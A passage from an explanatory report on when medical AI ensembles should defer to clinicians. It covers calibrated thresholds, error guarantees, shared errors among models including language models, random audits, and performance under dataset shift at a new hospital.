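| 4 | 33.0% (9.7–48.9%) | 83.3% (57.7–89.4%) |
| 5 | 3.0% (2.4–41.3%) | 55.0% (54.7–92.1%) |

The lower threshold varied so much because it depended on very few images. If about 9% of the 400 images received a "no biopsy" suggestion, as in the test groups, that would be about 35 images. With fewer than 50 such suggestions, a single error pushes the NPV below 98%, so the scores of one or two low-scoring malignant images could determine the threshold.

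In the third repetition, the system could advise against a biopsy for a nodule with an estimated 37% probability of cancer. An NPV target allows this because it limits the average error among all "no" answers, so many answers with a 1% risk of cancer can offset one with a 37% risk. Chow's rule limits the risk for each patient, so a lower threshold of 37.8% would make sense only if a missed cancer were about 2.6 times as bad as a review.

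To find out how many cases a reliable threshold needs, suppose the true error rate at a threshold is 2%. The probability of seeing no errors in n answered cases is 0.98ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 149. A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 2% therefore needs 149 answered cases without a single error. Each error raises the number:

| Error rate to rule out | Cases needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
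|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The table's counts include only cases that the ensemble answered, and only answers of the type being checked. At the rate in the thyroid study, getting 149 "no biopsy" suggestions would take about 1,700 labelled images, and the developers had 400. The table also applies only if the developer fixed the threshold before looking at the data. When a developer tries several thresholds on the same patients, it is more likely that one will look good by chance.

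### Learn-then-Test

Learn-then-Test is a procedure for choosing among many thresholds without being misled by luck. It comes from *Learn then Test* (2021), and its steps for an error rate are:

1. Choose the highest tolerable error rate α, and the accepted probability δ that the guarantee fails, such as 5%.
2. List the candidate thresholds.
3. For each candidate, count the answered patients n and the errors E in a labelled group that played no part in training.
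4. Calculate p, the probability of seeing E or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate were exactly α.
5. Accept the candidates whose p is small enough after a correction for testing several, and use the accepted threshold that answers the most patients. If no candidate passes, defer everyone.

There are two common corrections. Bonferroni's divides δ by the number of candidates. Fixed-sequence testing puts the candidates in an order decided in advance, tests each at the full δ and stops at the first failure. An invented example with α = 5% and δ = 5% shows the difference:

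| Candidate | Patients answered | Errors | Observed error rate | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0.006 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 | 1.3% | 0.018 |
| 3 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 0.124 |
| 4 | 250 | 6 | 2.4% | 0.031 |

With four candidates, the Bonferroni limit is 0.0125, and only the first passes. Fixed-sequence testing accepts the first two and stops at the third, so the hospital uses the second. The third fails even though its observed error rate is below 5%, because six errors in 200 answers is not strong enough evidence that the true rate is below 5%. The fourth would have passed if it had been tested.

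Fixed-sequence testing helps more when there are many candidate thresholds. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) uses it on a grid of 200. Showing an error rate of at most 2% on such a grid would take 411 error-free answers with Bonferroni's correction, compared with 149 with fixed-sequence testing. But the order of testing matters. If a developer starts with the strictest threshold, the ensemble may answer for only 40 patients, which is too few to pass even without errors, and the procedure stops at once. *Learn then Test* therefore also offers a version that starts from several points and divides δ among them.

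The procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen threshold has a true error rate of at most α. If many hospitals each followed it with δ = 5%, at most about one in twenty would choose a threshold whose true error rate exceeds α. The main assumption is that labelled and future patients are independent draws from the same population. The guarantee holds even if the score is poor, but a poor score leaves more patients for review.

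Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, compared Learn-then-Test with a simple threshold on medical exam questions that a language model answered eight times each. The simple threshold should have kept errors to 10%, but the error rate on new questions was 15.7%. Learn-then-Test found no acceptable threshold for all the questions together. When they applied it only to questions with eight identical first answers and allowed 15% errors, the system answered 55% of those questions, and 9.0% of its answers were wrong. After they enlarged the calibration group from about 370 questions to 875, it answered 89%. With little labelled data, the procedure therefore keeps errors within the limit but sends experts more cases than necessary, and adding labels reduces that number.

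*Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment* (Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues, 2024) applied Learn-then-Test to head CT scans, with one threshold for a guaranteed NPV and another for a guaranteed PPV. With targets of 95% for NPV and 90% for PPV, the system abstained on 14% of the scans and gave 8 false positives, compared with 233 for a single cut-off with the same NPV. Part of that reduction came from answering less often. The reported percentages imply that the system gave about 150 true positives, compared with about 285 for the single cut-off.

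The guarantee can fail if the labels used to choose the thresholds are wrong, because no statistical correction can repair them. In this study, those labels came from routine radiology reports. On a second set of 827 scans, which a senior neuroradiologist had labelled carefully, the NPV fell short of the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues think the routine labels had missed some abnormal scans, so the thresholds were based on a population that looked healthier than it was.

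### Limiting errors among the selected patients

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents StratCP, a 2026 method that selects which cases in a batch to answer and gives clinicians a list of possible diagnoses for the others. It works on the output of any model, so the score it uses could come from an ensemble. Jin, Moon and Zitnik's *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* takes the theory of the selection step from a 2023 paper by Jin and Candès.

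Suppose the system should report a certain mutation in a tumour, and the hospital tolerates 5% wrong reports. In its simplest form, the selection works like this:

1. For each new patient, count the labelled patients without the mutation whose score was at least as high. With n labelled patients in total, the patient's p-value is (1 + count) / (n + 1).
2. Sort the p-values of the m new patients from smallest to largest.
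3. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most k × 0.05 / m, and report the mutation for the first k patients.

With 999 labelled patients and 100 new ones, the system could report the mutation for ten patients if the tenth-smallest p-value were at most 10 × 0.05 / 100, or 0.005. For each of the ten, this means that at most four labelled patients without the mutation scored at least as high. The decision for one patient depends partly on the other new patients in the batch.

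This limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among the selected patients. The guarantee is weaker than Learn-then-Test's because it holds on average over many batches, and any one batch can do worse. A batch with no selected patients also counts as having no errors. If the system selected nobody in half of the batches and was wrong about 10% of the selected patients in the rest, its false discovery rate would be 5%. However, the method usually lets the system answer for more patients than Learn-then-Test does.

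StratCP gives each deferred patient a list of possible diagnoses that includes the true one for a chosen share of these patients, such as 95%. Deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so it sets the length of the lists using only labelled patients whom it would also have deferred. Like Learn-then-Test, it needs labelled patients who represent those the hospital will see.

Ordinary conformal prediction, the method StratCP modifies, also produces lists that contain the true diagnosis for 95% of patients, but that figure is an average over all patients. The error rate can exceed 5% among the cases where the list has only one entry, so automating those cases can be riskier than the 95% suggests. For example, suppose 50 of 1,000 lists omit the true diagnosis. If 500 of the lists have a single entry and 48 of the wrong ones are among them, 9.6% of the automated answers are wrong.

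Zitnik Lab found exactly this rate when it used ordinary conformal prediction to report IDH gene mutations from slides of brain tumours. With StratCP, the rate was 4.6%. On photographs of the retina with 39 possible conditions, both methods kept the rate within 5%, but StratCP selected an average of 119 patients, compared with 98 for the ordinary method. In a test of predicting which patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, would survive at least 18 months, StratCP was correct for 95.4% of those it selected, while taking the model's most likely answer was correct for 77.7%.

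Jin and colleagues estimate that diagnosing some gliomas from ordinary stained slides, without molecular tests, could save $12.5 million a year in the United States. They projected this figure from costs per case, and they leave trials in clinical practice to future work.

### When the disease is rarer

In the thyroid dataset, 71.5% of the images show cancer, but most thyroid nodules are benign. NPV and PPV depend on how common the disease is, even if the system treats each malignant and each benign image exactly as before. If π is the share of patients with the disease,

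NPV = (1 − π) × a / [(1 − π) × a + π × b],

where a is the share of benign images that get a "no" and b is the share of malignant images that get one. In the thyroid study, a was 429 / 1,426, or 30.1%, and b was 14 / 3,574, or 0.39%. The PPV follows in the same way from the shares that get a "yes", which were 79.8% of the malignant and 10.4% of the benign images.

Take 1,000 nodules, of which 50 are malignant. The system would recommend a biopsy for about 40 malignant and 99 benign ones, so the PPV would be 40 / 139, or 29%. The table repeats the calculation with the pooled counts:

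| Share with cancer | NPV | PPV | Sent to a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% | 28.8% | 57.6% |
| 10% | 99.9% | 46.1% | 55.6% |
| 30% | 99.4% | 76.7% | 47.6% |
| 50% | 98.7% | 88.5% | 39.7% |
| 71.5% (the dataset) | 96.8% | 95.1% | 31.1% |

Sadib and colleagues did the same calculation separately for each test group and found an average NPV of 99.95% and a PPV of 29.28% at 5% malignancy prevalence. The review rate also changes with prevalence, because the system deferred benign images three times as often as malignant ones. At 5% prevalence, a clinic would have to review nearly twice the study's 31% of nodules.

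A high negative predictive value (NPV) means little when a disease is rare. If 5% of patients have cancer, a system that ruled it out for everyone would have an NPV of 95% and miss every case. A hospital should therefore also ask what share of patients with the disease the system wrongly rules out, which would be 100% in this example.

The predicted probabilities also need correcting. If only the share of diseased patients changes, the developer can multiply each patient's odds, p / (1 − p), by the new odds of disease and divide by the old ones. For example, a predicted probability of 80% in the thyroid dataset corresponds to odds of 4. The odds of cancer were 2.51 in that dataset and would be 0.053 in a clinic where 5% of nodules are malignant. The corrected odds are 4 × 0.053 / 2.51 = 0.084, or a probability of about 8%. Thresholds from Chow's rule depend only on costs, so they can stay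 the same after this correction, but the developer has to reset any thresholds chosen to reach a certain NPV or PPV.

All this assumes that malignant nodules look the same to the system everywhere, and that benign ones do too, but the thyroid system did much worse on images from another source. A correction can also make a system less safe even where it seems to work. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict death from lung cancer within two years. The test used 123 patients from another dataset, 28 of whom had died within that time. The system released patients without review if survival was the only outcome on their conformal list.

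One of the models sent every patient to review before the correction and 42.5% afterwards, but the corrected model released without review 39% of the patients who went on to die. The share of lists that contained the true outcome hardly changed, from 91.7% to 91.0%, so the usual check of that share would not have revealed the problem. A 90% guarantee across all patients allows the lists to miss the true outcome for 10 in every 100. If about 23 in 100 die, those 10 could include more than two fifths of the deaths.

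Li and colleagues then calibrated separately on the patients who had died. The system now released only 1.7% of them, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to review. For a 10% error limit, this method needs at least nine deaths in the calibration group before it can release anyone, and a group of 31 contained seven on average. Li and colleagues conclude that the shortage of deaths was the obstacle, but it cannot have been the only one. When they enlarged the calibration group to 61, nearly every split had enough deaths, and the system still sent 85% of patients to review. The model probably did not distinguish patients who died from those who survived well enough.

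### Capping the number of reviews

A hospital with few specialists may want a firm limit on deferrals. The developer can rank the patients used to set the threshold by how uncertain their predictions are, then choose a threshold that defers the most uncertain 20%, for example. This sets the average share of patients deferred but not the daily number. If a clinic sees 100 patients a day and has time for 20 reviews, a threshold that defers 20% on average will send more than 20 patients to review on about 44% of days. To stay within 20 on at least 95% of days, the average would have to be about 14%. The clinic could instead defer the 20 patients with the most uncertain predictions each day, but on a day with many difficult cases the system would then automate some that it would normally defer.

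The limit also has to cover all cases sent to review, whatever the reason. In the thyroid study, the disagreement gate sent about 20% of the images to radiologists, but the total was 31% because images between the two probability thresholds were sent too. The total ranged from 23% to 39% across individual test groups.

Massafra, Comes and colleagues (2022), in *A machine learning ensemble approach for 5- and 10-year breast cancer*, capped the share of patients their system could leave without an answer at 25%. They used the records of 529 breast cancer patients to predict whether the cancer would return or a new tumour would appear. Three models voted under rules with eight adjustable settings, and the system gave no answer when their scores conflicted. The researchers tried 390,625 combinations of settings and kept the one with the best c-statistic among those that met the cap. The cap applied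 to the median share across ten test groups, so up to half of the groups could exceed it.

The system abstained on a median of 23.4% of patients at five years and 23.6% at ten. Its c-statistic was 0.77 at five years and 0.76 at ten, compared with 0.66 and 0.68 for a single model trained on all the data. These gains are probably overstated. The researchers appear to have chosen the settings using the same ten test groups on which they report the results, and among hundreds of thousands of combinations, some will fit those patients by luck. The single model was also scored on every patient, including the nearly one quarter on whom the ensemble abstained.

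## Finding the errors on which all models agree

Votes, confidence and disagreement can catch an error only if some member shows doubt.

Errors without such doubt can be common, as in the chest X-ray study by Lockfisch and colleagues. Two EfficientNetB2 models disagreed on only 2.7% of answers, although on average at least 16.4% of their answers were wrong. Each answer was yes or no, so when the models disagreed, exactly one was wrong. Both models were therefore wrong on at least 16.4% − 2.7% / 2, or 15.0%, of the questions. A system that required both models to agree would answer 97.3% of the questions and get at least 15.5% of those wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues attribute this to biases that all the models had learned.

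### Why models make the same mistakes

Models trained on the same labels also learn the faults in those labels. The X-ray dataset marks some findings as uncertain. Before training, Lockfisch and colleagues changed "uncertain" to "yes" for partial lung collapse, fluid in the lungs and fluid around the lungs, and to "no" for all other findings. If that choice is wrong for some kind of image, training with a new random seed won't correct it. If the test labels come from the same source, they can also hide the error, because a wrong answer shared by all the models can count as correct.

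Shared training images have a similar effect. If most training images of a collapsed lung also show the chest drain used to treat it, all the models may learn to detect the drain and miss untreated patients. Shared pretraining matters too, since the 50 models in each set started from the same ImageNet weights.

Missing information affects every model in an ensemble, however it was trained. If a tumour does not show on a scan, no model can find it there, and the models may not become less certain. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed key details from medical exam questions and measured how many answers language models still rated as plausible. Removing the details increased the models' uncertainty much less than adding an "abstain" option did.

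### A floor under the error rate

To illustrate how shared errors affect an ensemble, suppose all its models are right about 850 of 1,000 patients and all are wrong about 40. For each of the other 110, every model independently has a 70% chance of being right. A single model would then make 40 + 110 × 0.3 = 73 errors on average.

Five models all give the right answer for 110 × 0.7⁵, or about 18, of the 110 difficult patients. They all give the wrong answer for 110 × 0.3⁵, or about 0.3. The table shows the results for several ensemble sizes when the system requires unanimity:

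| Members | Patients automated | Wrong answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 73 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 954 | 50 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 909 | 40 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 893 | 40 | 4.5% |

Going from five models to ten sends 16 more patients to clinicians but prevents almost no errors, because the five models were already right about nearly all of those 16. As the ensemble grows, the selective risk approaches 40 / (40 + 850), or 4.5%, where 40 is the number of patients every model gets wrong and 850 is the number every model gets right. A stricter voting rule cannot lower the risk further, because the models are unanimous on both groups.

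The number of errors on which all models agree depends on which models the developer chooses. When Lockfisch and colleagues replaced EfficientNet-B0 with the larger B4, the models disagreed on some abdominal CT and retinal images that all the smaller models had misclassified, so an ensemble could defer them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The hope that more models will give safer answers has a mathematical basis. In 1785, Condorcet showed that a majority vote becomes more reliable as a jury grows, provided that each juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of three jurors is right 90% of the time, and a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time.

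Unanimity should be stronger evidence still. If n independent jurors with accuracy p all give the same answer to a yes-or-no question, that answer is right with probability

pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ).

If five jurors are each right 80% of the time, the formula gives their unanimous verdict a 1,024 / 1,025, or 99.9%, chance of being right. Each model in the invented example is right about 92.7% of patients, so the formula predicts that about three in a million unanimous answers from five models will be wrong, but 44,000 in a million actually are.

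The prediction fails because the models err on the same patients. For the 110 difficult patients, p is 70%, so voting helps. For the 40 patients, p is zero, so each additional vote only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the same thing happens when a user asks one language model the same question many times. The answers are independent for that question, but if the model is usually wrong about it, more answers make a wrong majority more likely. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* tested four models on 94 cases. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 70 at the first attempt and on 68 after a majority vote of 20 attempts. Only Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved significantly, from 46 cases to 52.

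Sasahara and colleagues mainly show how often good advisers disagree. Among 20 independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61% of cases. As the panel grows, such a split eventually becomes more likely than a correct majority if each adviser's accuracy is below 80%, but not if it is 80% or higher.

A hospital can therefore treat too little disagreement as a warning. Five independent models with 92.7% accuracy would disagree on 31% of patients, but the five in the example disagree on only 9%. The hospital can't tell from the gap alone whether the models share a bias or some patients are much harder than others. In both cases, the errors are concentrated on the same patients, so Condorcet's formula will overstate how reliable a unanimous answer is.

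### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures this concentration with a formula from survey statistics. For k models whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

In the invented example, φ is 0.66, so five models are equivalent to 1.4 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise this above 1 / 0.66, or 1.5.

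Kohli applied the formula to nine language models, from seven families, that judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With a correlation of 0.39, the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected under independence. When they all gave the same answer, it was right 90.9% of the time, compared with a predicted 99.99%. Weighting the models by accuracy, or combining their votes in other established ways, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent voters.

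The correct answer in this test was the one most of 100 human annotators chose, and the annotators were divided on many items. Some of the answers counted as errors shared by the models may therefore be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence. This would be less of a problem with diagnoses confirmed by biopsy.

### Eight identical answers from one language model

Wang and colleagues measured unanimous errors in medicine directly. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, and drew eight answers to each question. These are the results for questions on which all eight first answers matched:

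| Question set | Questions with eight matching answers | Share of those answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (Indian entrance exams) | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

On MedQA, 100 of Qwen3-8B's 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. The rate was 6.2% for HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model of similar size trained for medical reasoning. On the expert-level questions, Qwen3-8B was hardly better than guessing, yet its eight samples agreed on more than a quarter of them.

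When the first answers differed, the system retrieved medical documents, showed the model its previous answers and asked again, for up to eight rounds. When the samples first agreed in the fourth round, their answer was wrong 58.2% of the time. These were harder questions, but the instructions also pushed the samples to agree by asking for answers with "lower entropy", meaning less uncertainty.

*Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) compares models' votes on the same 11,094 medical questions before and after they consulted each other, which separates the effect of consultation from that of question difficulty. With Qwen3-32B, the share of questions with a unanimous answer rose from 67.6% to 94.2%, and the share with a unanimous wrong answer rose from 14.8% to 27.0%. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same pattern. A system that uses agreement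 to decide which cases to automate should therefore record the votes before the models see each other's answers.

### Larger models and different developers

Unanimous errors also occur with larger models. Before any consultation, 22% of the unanimous answers from Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) and 23% of those from Llama-3.3-70B (70 billion) were wrong. The questions differ from those of Wang and colleagues, so the figures don't show whether larger models make fewer unanimous errors.

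*From Small to Large* has the closest measurement for current models. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested twelve models from six developers, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen 3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 3,076 medical questions. On the 1,273 MedQA questions, all twelve were right on 668 and all twelve were wrong on 12. They may not have chosen the same wrong answer on those 12, so at most 12 of 680 unanimous answers, or 1.8%, were wrong. That is far below the 13.4% for Qwen3-8B, though the models agreed on only a slightly smaller share of questions, about 53%.

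Across Nananukul and Kejriwal's four question sets, all twelve models were wrong on 107 questions, so up to 6.9% of unanimous answers were wrong. On 94 of the 107, at least eight models chose the same wrong answer. Some of these answers may not be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not one of the twelve, judged the official answer to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous for 65 of the 107. But a language model's judgment is weak evidence here because it may share the other models' mistakes, and Nananukul and Kejriwal did not have clinicians review the questions.

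Twelve models may also be more than are necessary. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026), a single model, JEV, assigned its answer a probability of at least 90% on 69% of 1,273 questions, and 1.7% of those answers were wrong. MedQA's test set also has 1,273 questions. If they are the same questions, JEV's answers above that threshold were about as accurate as those on which all twelve models agreed, and they covered more of the questions.

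Errors also coincide among leading models from different developers. *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions* reports that GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro got 5, 8 and 9 of 233 questions wrong. Its significance tests suggest that these errors overlap heavily, although it concludes that the models' error patterns differ considerably. The reported p-values, 0.375 for GPT-5.1 against Claude and 0.219 for GPT-5.1 against Gemini, are what McNemar's exact test gives if GPT-5.1 shared four of its five errors with each of the others. In that case, all three models were wrong on at least three of the same questions, whereas the expected number would be 0.007 if their errors were independent.

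Exam questions probably make all these panels look safer than they would be in a clinic, where there are no answer choices. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the choices, the models' average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) used a more open task, in which GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash judged whether a medical response was appropriate. All four models approved 31 responses. One clinician agreed with 84% of these approvals and a stricter one with 74%. Since the clinicians also differed from each other, some of their disagreement with the models comes from different standards rather than model errors.

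### Adding a different kind of member

Adding a model lowers the floor only if it is right on some cases that all the others get wrong. In the invented example, five more models of the original kind would catch none of the 40 errors that the first five share. Suppose the hospital instead adds a sixth model that it trained on other patients with other labels. This model correctly classifies half of those 40 patients but misclassifies 5% of the 850 easy ones. Requiring all six models to agree would catch 20 errors and send 68 more patients to review, or between three and four reviews for each error caught. The selective risk would fall from 4.4% to 2.4%.

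Using models from different developers does not guarantee that kind of difference, as the nine models in Kohli's study show. Models' errors may overlap less on open-ended cases. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each model scored worst and found an average overlap of 0.24 (the cases two models share divided by all cases on either list). This equals about 39 shared cases out of 100, so a second model would often do better where the first does badly, but far from always.

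A varied panel can also be more accurate than its members and still be unsafe. The company Sully AI built a panel from several public models, each acting as a different medical specialist. *Second Opinion Matters* (Kumthekar, Tilley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel answered 61.2% of MedXpertQA questions correctly, compared with 53.0% for OpenAI's o3, but still got almost four in ten wrong.

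Adding people may help more than adding further models. Kohli found that the human annotators were worth 5.8 effective votes on the main task, compared with 2.2 for the models. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* reports that five language models together were about as good as the best of them at listing the right diagnosis first, and that groups combining people and models were the most accurate. But a hospital that wants to automate any of its cases can use human votes on only some of them.

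The developer of an imaging ensemble can choose the new member based on the suspected cause of the shared errors. If the labels are in doubt, the new model could learn from biopsy results instead of radiology reports. If the scan lacks the necessary information, the model could use blood test results along with the scan.

### Checking for unfamiliar inputs

Another safeguard checks whether the input resembles the training data, rather than whether the models' answers agree. A common version compares a network's internal representation of a new image with its representations of the training images. If even the nearest training image is too different, the system sends the patient to an expert. The developer can set the limit to defer, for example, 1% of ordinary patients.

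Such a check can stop a blurred scan, a scan of the wrong body part or an image from an unusual device, even if all the models agree. It can catch few shared errors on ordinary-looking images. The X-ray networks of Lockfisch and colleagues made their errors on test images from the same collection as the training images, so most of those images would probably have passed the check. Wrong labels and missing facts do not make an image look unusual either. The check is more useful when a system moves to a new hospital.

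### Challenging an agreed answer

Wang and colleagues designed a method called ProbeGuard to find wrong answers among the unanimous ones. Its main test looks for evidence against the answer:

1. The language model writes two to four search queries for evidence that could contradict the agreed answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight medical documents.
3. The model answers the question eight more times with these documents, under instructions to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.
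4. The share of the new answers that keep the original choice is the "keep rate". A low keep rate counts against the answer.

Across three question sets, the majority abandoned 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers and 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones. Further tests on MedQA showed that the documents, rather than the pressure to reconsider, caused most of these changes:

| What the model received | Wrong answers abandoned | Correct answers abandoned |
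|---|---|---|
| Challenge and counter-evidence | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge only | 0% | 0% |
| Challenge and unrelated documents | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Counter-evidence with neutral instructions | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The difference is real but too small to make unanimous answers safe. If the system deferred every MedQA question on which the majority changed its answer, it would defer 14 wrong answers and about 27 correct ones. Of the remaining 705 answers, 86 would still be wrong, so the error rate would fall only from 13.4% to 12.2%.

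ProbeGuard gets more information from the test by using the exact keep rate and checking whether the eight explanations support one another. With both scores, a randomly chosen correct unanimous answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one 68.5% of the time on MedQA, where 50% would be chance. When Wang and colleagues used Learn-then-Test to limit errors to 10%, the system could answer only 22% of the unanimous questions, even with the larger calibration group. The test also takes a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds for the original answers.

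Comparing explanations may work less well in a panel of different models. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that pairs of models gave the same clinical answer 81% of the time, but on average only 8.8% of the medical concepts that either model cited appeared in both explanations. If models that agree normally give different reasons, then different reasons are a poor warning of a shared error.

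A challenge without outside evidence can also make a model less accurate. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All*, Lu, Lin and Zhang (2026) tested a "devil's advocate", a second agent that criticizes the first answer, on 2,000 hospital discharge records. The share of patients for whom the model selected exactly the right diagnoses rose from 44% to 57% with Llama-3.1-70B and from 50% to 66% with Gemma-3-27B, but fell from 60% to 47% with GPT-OSS-20B. A developer would therefore have to test the challenge on each model separately. None of this applies directly to an image classifier, which cannot read documents or evaluate an objection.

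### Auditing automated cases at random

Unlike all these remedies, a random audit does not depend on guessing what kind of error the models share. A clinician examines a random sample of the automated cases without seeing the system's answers, and the hospital counts how often the system was wrong.

Without an audit, errors in automated cases can go unnoticed. When the system defers a patient, a clinician makes the diagnosis, and when it recommends a biopsy, the result shows whether it was right. But a patient it clears may have no further tests. The thyroid system of Sadib and colleagues suggested no biopsy for 14 malignant nodules, and these errors were found only because the dataset contained a diagnosis for every image. A clinic that followed these suggestions would not have taken the tissue that could reveal the mistakes. If it later recorded those nodules as benign and retrained its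 models on those labels, the new models would learn the same errors.

As with thresholds, the number of cases to audit depends on the error rate the hospital wants to rule out. If an audit of 300 cases finds no errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is just under 5%. Thirty cases would be far too few, because even at the 4.4% error rate of the five-model example, an audit of that size would find no errors about a quarter of the time.

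Showing that a system is safe takes much longer than noticing that it is unsafe. If the hospital in the example saw 1,000 patients a month and audited 5% of the automated cases, it would check about 45 a month and take almost seven months to reach 300. But if 4.4% of the automated cases were wrong, the hospital would have an 87% chance of finding at least one error in the first month.

The calculation assumes that the auditor recognizes every error. If auditors miss half of them, an audit of 300 cases that finds no errors rules out only error rates above 2%. An auditor who looks at the same scan as the models may also miss a tumour that isn't visible on it, so the audit should use later tests or follow-up where possible.

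When a disease is rare, auditing cleared patients reveals little, as does a high NPV, because almost all cleared patients are healthy even if the system misses many cases. The hospital can instead start from the patients who were later diagnosed with cancer, there or elsewhere, and count how many the system had cleared.

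## Checking the system at a new hospital and across patient groups

A threshold that is safe at the hospital where the developer set it may be unsafe at another. The new hospital may have different scanners, take measurements differently, treat sicker patients or record diagnoses by other rules. Researchers use the term "dataset shift" for any such difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to later. It can also happen within one hospital, for example when the radiology department replaces a scanner.

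Dataset shift makes thresholds fail in two ways. Sometimes the members become unsure or start to disagree, and the system abstains on so many patients that it saves hardly any work. Sometimes the members go on agreeing while more of their answers are wrong. The two failures look different in the system's daily figures:

| Daily figure | When abstention rises | When the members agree on wrong answers |
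|---|---|---|
| Share of patients deferred | Well above the usual level | Normal, or even lower |
| Disagreement between members | Usually higher | Normal, or even lower |
| Share of "yes" among automated answers | May change | May change |
| Errors among automated cases, once someone checks them | May rise as well | Rise |

Staff will easily notice if more cases are sent for review, but they may not notice that the models are agreeing on wrong answers until someone compares those answers with confirmed diagnoses. An unexplained change in the share of "yes" answers can be a sign of such errors, though it may only mean that the hospital is seeing different patients.

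### The thyroid system on images from elsewhere

Sadib and colleagues trained another five-member ensemble on their thyroid dataset, fixed its calibration and thresholds, and ran it without adapting it on TN3K, a separate collection. The TN3K test set has 614 ultrasound images, 236 of them malignant. The c-statistic (AUC) fell from 0.94 on the original dataset to 0.79 on TN3K. The calibration error, the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, rose from 0.014 to 0.190.

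The thresholds they had chosen in advance for this test were stricter than the ones described earlier. The limit on disagreement was meant to let 50% of images through, rather than 80%. On TN3K only 20.5% got through, and the system sent 83.7% of all images to a radiologist. The fair comparison with the original results uses the 80% limit:

| | Original dataset, 80% limit | TN3K, 80% limit | TN3K, 50% limit |
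|---|---|---|---|
| No biopsy suggested | 8.9% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Biopsy recommended | 60.0% | 36.0% | 15.3% |
| Radiologist review | 31.1% | 63.0% | 83.7% |
| PPV of a biopsy recommendation | 95.1% | 62.4% | 76.6% |
| Malignant images wrongly ruled out | 14 of 3,574 | 0 of 236 | 0 of 236 |

The system ruled out no malignant images on TN3K, but it ruled out only six images in total. Six correct answers are compatible with a true error rate of up to 39%. Even the original rate of 14 in 3,574 would produce only about one wrongly ruled-out image among 236, so finding none is weak evidence of a low error rate.

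Part of the change comes from the mix of patients, because 38% of the TN3K images are malignant, compared with 71.5% in the original dataset. This difference alone would have raised the review rate from 31% to 44% and lowered the PPV from 95% to 83%. The review rate actually rose to 63% and the PPV fell to 62%, because the system also handled benign and malignant images differently than before. It recommended a biopsy for 22% of the benign images, up from 10%, and for 58% of the malignant ones, down from 80%.

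The system therefore deferred twice as many images and still got many of the remaining ones wrong. Changing the limit on disagreement did not help. Sadib and colleagues tried five limits, and the PPV stayed between 62% and 77%, far below the target of 95%. Some of the decline in performance may have occurred because the two datasets mark nodules differently and the researchers had to crop the images differently.

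In one endoscopy study, abstention did not make up for a large shift between training and test images. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained five networks to tell abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract. The ensemble was correct on 96.6% of images when the training and test sets were a random split of one collection, but on only 68.3% when the networks were trained on images of one resolution and tested on images of other resolutions. Answering only for the quarter of images with the most confident predictions and deferring the rest raised accuracy to 85.2%, which was still lower than on the random split with no deferral.

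The comparison exaggerates the effect of resolution. The networks in the second test learned from only 837 images, and images with different resolutions may also show different organs or diseases. But a system moved to a new hospital could realistically face both a small training set and several differences at once.

### Seventy sepsis algorithms at three hospitals

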